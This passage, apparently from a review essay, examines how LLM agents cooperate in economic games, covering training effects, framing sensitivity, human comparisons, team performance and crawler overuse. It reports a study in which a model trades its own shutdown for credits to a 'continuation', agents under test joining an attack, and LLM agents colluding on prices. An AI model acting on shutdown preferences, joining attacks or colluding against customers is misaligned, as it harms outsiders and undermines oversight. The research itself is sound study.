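Most of the drop in cooperation came with the training on example answers, before any training on preferences or rewards. This is the opposite of what Li and Shirado's conjecture predicts, at least for small models. Averaged over six games, showing agents 40 past rounds instead of two also lowered cooperation by about 1 point in the first stage and by about 8 and 11 points in the two later stages.

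However, the earliest versions may have cooperated without taking the rules into account, rather than out of generosity. Their contributions hardly changed when the return halved, and in a version of the prisoner's dilemma they cooperated about 54% of the time whatever the payoffs. If they weren't taking the rules into account, later training taught the models to respond to incentives, and cooperation fell as a result.

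*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar evidence. It uses the internal layers of Llama-3-8B to estimate which move the model is leaning towards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the version trained only to predict text leaned almost entirely towards cooperation, while the version trained to follow instructions shifted towards defection in its last layer. This is one small model, but the text-prediction version's leaning towards cooperation can't have come from training it to be helpful.

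Kumar and colleagues showed that training can change cooperation by altering models' trust with artificial documents. Nobody outside the companies that make GPT, Gemini and Claude has repeated such a controlled comparison on those models, so the idea that training explains their differences remains conjecture.

### One model, two descriptions

Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 96% of Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemmas but only 8.3% of Affonso's. Li and Shirado described cooperation as giving points to a partner in a single encounter, while Affonso listed the payoffs of two options labelled with arbitrary letters and said there would be ten rounds. The experiments differ in too many ways to identify the cause, but this gap for a single model is wider than the gap between the most and least cooperative models in Affonso's comparison.

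Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, tested a smaller change in wording. Their agents chose between tasks that earned credits for themselves and for another agent. An agent that could not pay for its upkeep was shut down. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol usually accepted its own shutdown to give 10,000 extra credits to another agent described as its "continuation". When the experimenters called the other agent a "fork" and changed nothing else, the model almost never did.

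The models also responded differently to incentives. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 became more generous when future partners would see their choices, while Claude Fable 5.1 was generous to nearly everyone either way. But when told in the prompt that many repeated tests would measure the average credits earned, Sol gave far less and Fable began to favour copies of itself. Perrault and Wilder stress that current models' dispositions change easily with such framing.

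Familiarity with famous games is the least tested explanation. A model may recognise the prisoner's dilemma and repeat advice from its training text, as Vallinder and Hughes suspected for the donor game. When Zúñiga Bolívar disguised the game as real-world situations, aggressive takeovers became more common for all four Chinese models. But a story about trade also introduces new goals and new ideas of what is acceptable, which could also explain the increase. Isolating familiarity would require comparing a famous game with an unfamiliar one that has the same incentives and equally plain instructions.

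## How far do the results carry beyond the experiments?

Researchers run experiments with agents for two purposes. Some use agents as cheaper substitutes for human participants and hope to learn how people would behave. Others want to know how the agents themselves will behave once companies and individuals deploy them. An agent that suits one purpose may not suit the other. For example, an agent that never free rides would be a poor substitute for a person but might be a good agent to deploy.

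### Agents as substitutes for people

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) compared 12 open-weights models with published results from human experiments. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, people's average cooperation rate lies between 20% and 50%, depending on the study. Over ten rounds, no model fell within that range. Ten models cooperated 73% to 100% of the time, and the other two cooperated 7% and 0% of the time.

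The public goods game used Fehr and Gächter's return of 0.4 per contributed token. The table shows the share of available tokens contributed by people, four of the models, and a conventional program that bases its contributions on those of others.

| | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 15% |
| Qwen3-32B | 15% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 50% | 50% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 50% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55% | 97% |
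| Conditional cooperator (no language model) | 48% | 7% |

Eight of the 11 models with complete data started close to the human level, but none finished close to it. Of the 11, seven contributed more by the end and three contributed the same. Only Qwen3-32B contributed less, and it started so low that it had little room to fall. The first-round match may also be weaker evidence of similarity than it seems, because half is an obvious amount to give, and Qwen3-14B gave exactly half throughout.

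The option to punish, which raises people's contributions, lowered final contributions in four of nine models, in line with Teo's results.

The largest of these models has 32 billion parameters and several date from 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence about the strongest current models. Some other models cooperate at human rates, as GPT-4.1 Mini did in Affonso's ten-round prisoner's dilemma, but matching the human average does not show that a model responds to circumstances as people do.

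### The same contribution at any risk

Huynh and colleagues tested such responses with five newer models in their game about preventing a shared disaster. They varied the probability of disaster, *p*, from 0 to 100%. If six players reach the target by contributing equally, each keeps 20 of the original 40 units. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40 × (1 − *p*) units on average. These amounts are equal when *p* is 50%, so a group that wants the highest average payoff should contribute nothing when *p* is lower and reach the target when it is higher.

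In an earlier experiment where people played by these rules, half of the groups raised enough at a 90% risk, but none did at 10%. The table shows the average number of units each agent contributed.

| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.6 Luna | Qwen3-235B | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary prompt** | | | | | |
| No risk | 20.9 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 18.0 | 37.4 |
| 10% and 90% risk combined | 20.9 | 20.0 | 19.9 | 18.4 | 35.1 |
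| **Told that only their own payoff matters** | | | | | |
| No risk | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 36.7 |
| 10% risk | 19.8 | 20.2 | 7.7 | 6.4 | 36.7 |
| 90% risk | 20.2 | 20.0 | 20.1 | 10.1 | 38.7 |

With the ordinary prompt, every model except Grok contributed roughly an equal share at all risks above zero. A very cautious player might do the same to avoid losing everything, but caution can't explain why four of the models also contributed when there was no risk, since this only cost them money and helped nobody. A clear instruction to pursue their own payoff mostly stopped Claude and Gemini from contributing at zero risk, but they still gave a full share at a 10% risk. Only GPT-5.6 Luna went from giving little at low risk to giving a full share at high risk.

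When the researchers asked Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna in separate questions which choice paid more, the models mostly answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk changed, but their contributions stayed the same.

The models adapted more to their partners than to the level of risk. When five scripted partners never contributed, the target was impossible to reach. Once the record made this certain, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna gave almost nothing more, but Qwen and Grok each wasted over 11 more units per game. For every model except Grok, the type of partner explained at least 69% of the variation in contributions, and the level of risk explained very little.

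Because these models contribute steadily, they are poor substitutes for people, but they could be useful in a real group facing a serious danger. Gemini's groups reached the target in every game. Steady contributions are wasteful when the danger is small, however, and Grok contributed too much at every risk level. Its agents could expect to keep 5 units on average across risk levels, compared with 25.5 under the best group strategy.

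### What more runs would not reveal

Huynh and colleagues played ten games per condition, and many of the experiments described earlier had five runs or fewer. If a group succeeds in all five runs, the exact 95% confidence interval for its true success rate still extends down to 48%, so a difference of one or two successes between models is weak evidence that their true success rates differ.

More runs would narrow that interval, but only for one version of the instructions. Bin Tareaf ran the ordinary prisoner's dilemma 30 times with Qwen3-14B, which cooperated about 85% of the time with little variation between runs. Listing the two moves in the opposite order lowered its cooperation by 58 percentage points, to about 27%, which is inside the human range. A researcher who had used that order might have concluded that the model cooperates as much as people do.

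Changes that leave the information the same made a significant difference in 8 of 71 comparisons. Changes to the content or setting did so in 56 of 111. These included a different group size, a new description of the agent, and an instruction to reason step by step, which lowered Qwen3-8B's cooperation by 99 points.

Bin Tareaf also changed the payoffs of familiar games to test whether models were repeating results from their training text. In the ultimatum game, one player offers another a share of 100 points, and normally both get nothing if the second player refuses. In the new version, the second player got 40 points for refusing, so it made sense to refuse any smaller offer and accept any larger one. Only a version of DeepSeek-R1, the one model trained for reasoning, did this consistently. Two models moved the lowest offer they would accept only part of the way to 40, and two moved it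 in the wrong direction.

A model that relied on memory alone would have kept its old threshold, so the wrong moves suggest that some models misunderstood the payoffs. The repeated game gave clearer evidence of memory, since three of ten models defected in the final round even when they had no reason to. A model can therefore do poorly on an altered game either because it relies on memory or because it misunderstands the payoffs.

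Another problem is that copies of one model can coordinate too easily. In Bin Tareaf's naming game, 24 copies met in pairs and tried to choose the same name from a list of ten. Ten of the 12 models usually settled on a common name, as human groups do. Even when every agent saw the list in a different order, groups that agreed did so at least twice as fast as a standard simulation of negotiation. Bin Tareaf attributes the speed to the copies' shared preference for certain names. Agents from different companies may not share such a preference.

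Averaging two models' separate results does not predict how they will do together. In the collective-risk game, Gemini's groups always reached the target and Qwen3-235B's groups almost never did. When one Qwen agent replaced a Gemini agent, only 11 of 30 groups succeeded, because Qwen usually skipped the last payment. But most groups of five Qwen agents and one Grok agent succeeded, because Grok overpaid.

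### From games to scientific work

Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, tested whether games predict the behaviour of working agents, using 41 open-weights models of up to 70 billion parameters. They measured each model's behaviour in six games, then had copies of it analyse data and write a scientific report.

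Four teams of two or three agents worked in sequence, each using what the previous teams had produced. The teams shared a single computing budget of between $0.50 and $10. The datasets were artificial, so the researchers knew the correct findings. Another language model scored the reports from 0 to 1 for accuracy, quality and completeness.

The table shows how much higher or lower the scores were when a model showed one standard deviation more of a behaviour, with the other measured factors held constant.

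| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking more from a shared budget for team production | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Making more effort when the lowest effort sets everyone's reward | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Contributing more to prevent a disaster | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
| Contributing more to the group's fund | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |
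| Taking more from a common pool | −0.065 | +0.651 | No clear effect |
| Taking more from a common pool when others can punish | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |

These results do not support a general rule that more cooperative models do better work, because models that gave more to the group's fund wrote less accurate and less complete reports. Only the first behaviour had a clear effect in the same direction on all three scores, and it does not simply measure selfishness. In that game, ten players in two teams each take between 0 and 10 units from a budget of 200, and a team's output depends on the product of its members' amounts. If all players take the same whole number of units, that number must be at least 6 for either team to succeed, and taking more than 6 is wasteful.

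The large opposite effects on quality in the last two rows also need caution. The two games are almost identical, so a model probably behaves similarly in both, and the calculation may be unable to separate the two effects. The analysis uses results from 3,473 conditions, but a model's behaviour in the games is the same in all of its conditions, so the evidence about that behaviour comes from only 41 models. The printed formula does not allow for other lasting differences between models, which probably makes the estimates look more certain than they are.

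Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens report an association and don't claim that it is causal. They see the games as a quick way to screen models, since all six take about 1.5 minutes to run, compared with 10.4 minutes for one scientific project. Even if this works for teams like those in the study, whose members had the same task and the same user, the study doesn't test whether games predict what happens between agents whose users want different things.

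### When a role outweighs the payoffs

Agents in simple games lack the roles that working agents often have, such as representing a company. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) tested the effect of roles with four small open-weights models. Four agents played an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen. Each chose once between an environmentally friendly option and a harmful one, such as clean or polluting production.

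In 12 of the 53 scenarios, the payoffs favoured harm. If all four agents chose the harmful option, none could gain by switching alone. Some agents received a short description of their role's motives, while others received only the role's name and an instruction to act strategically. Some also saw a table of everyone's payoffs.

With the descriptions, the four agents almost never all chose the harmful option in these scenarios, even when they could see that it was to their advantage. With the payoff table and no descriptions, all four chose it in 65% of runs with Qwen2.5-7B, 90% with Qwen2.5-32B, and none with Llama-3.1-8B or Mistral-7B.

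The other 41 scenarios complicate the explanation that Qwen agents follow incentives once their roles no longer interfere. In those scenarios, the stable outcome was for everyone to choose the friendly option. Without descriptions or a payoff table, Qwen2.5-32B's groups reached a stable outcome in 96.1% of runs. Adding the table lowered this to 16.6%, even though the payoffs favoured the friendly outcome. The table listed four payoffs for each of 16 possible outcomes, which Manoranjan and Gaikwad acknowledge may have been too much for the models to process.

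The wording of a role matters too. Seven versions of the role descriptions led to more than two different outcomes per scenario on average. Roles can also reduce cooperation. In Bin Tareaf's prisoner's dilemma, describing agents as self-interested eliminated cooperation in two models. A test that omits the role a model will have in deployment may therefore be a poor guide to how it will behave there.

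### Crawlers on shared websites

All the results so far, including those on shared energy storage, come from simulations. Evidence of overuse outside simulations comes from Willis and colleagues' example of web crawlers, data-collecting programs that overloaded small code-hosting sites.

One such site is SourceHut. In *Please stop externalizing your costs directly into my face*, its founder, DeVault (2025), reported dozens of brief outages a week and said he spent between 20% and 100% of his time each week dealing with crawlers. The requests came from tens of thousands of addresses, and each address made at most one request in any period he and his colleagues measured. The site therefore could not tell whom to exclude, which is the same difficulty that cooperators have in a large anonymous group.

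SourceHut's incident notices list 336.5 hours of "downtime" for an incident that began in January 2025 (SourceHut, 2025) and 168.5 hours for one in March (SourceHut, 2025). Each figure covers the whole time from when the incident was opened to when it was closed. The January notice describes the problem as contained, so the figures do not measure continuous outages.

In March the site installed software that makes some visitors' browsers solve a small computing problem before they can see a page. This is little work for one reader's browser, but the work adds up for a crawler that requests a great many pages. The trouble with crawlers returned in June 2026, when SourceHut (2026) reported that they had got past its usual defences. The site disabled a large part of its web service to keep the rest running.

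Larger sites bear such costs too. According to The Signpost (2025), a newspaper about Wikipedia and related projects, bots account for 65% of the Wikimedia Foundation's most expensive traffic. Slides from the Foundation attribute this to crawlers also requesting obscure pages, which have to come from a main data centre, while human readers often want the same popular pages, which nearby servers keep ready. Engadget's *Wikipedia is struggling with voracious AI bot crawlers* reports that bandwidth used to download images, videos and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024.

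These cases show that automated programs can overload a shared resource, and that much of the burden falls on people who gain nothing from the downloads. They do not show how language-model agents would behave in the same position, because a crawler that collects data for training a model need not use a model to decide how much to take.

### Cooperation at others' expense

Most of the experiments measure only the players' payoffs, so they would not capture any harm that cooperation does to outsiders. In July 2026, several hundred AI agents under test joined in an attack, according to an investigation that the evaluation organisation METR published in August.

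Price collusion is a less dramatic example. Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs them $6 each, to 100 customers who buy from the cheaper seller or divide equally if the prices match. Each seller can charge $9 or $10:

| | Second seller charges $10 | Second seller charges $9 |
|---|---|---|
| First seller charges $10 | $200, $200 | $0, $300 |
| First seller charges $9 | $300, $0 | $150, $150 |

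This is a prisoner's dilemma in which charging $10 is the cooperative move. If both sellers charge $10, they earn $100 more in total than if both charge $9, and the customers pay $100 more. The sellers' welfare efficiency is then 1, the highest possible, because the customers are not players and their losses are not counted. Manoranjan and Gaikwad cite earlier research in which language-model agents did collude when setting prices.

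Repeated meetings, public promises, records of past conduct and penalties for charging less could all help the sellers keep the price at $10. Customers in this market benefit when a seller defects, so a mechanism that makes the sellers more cooperative makes the customers worse off.
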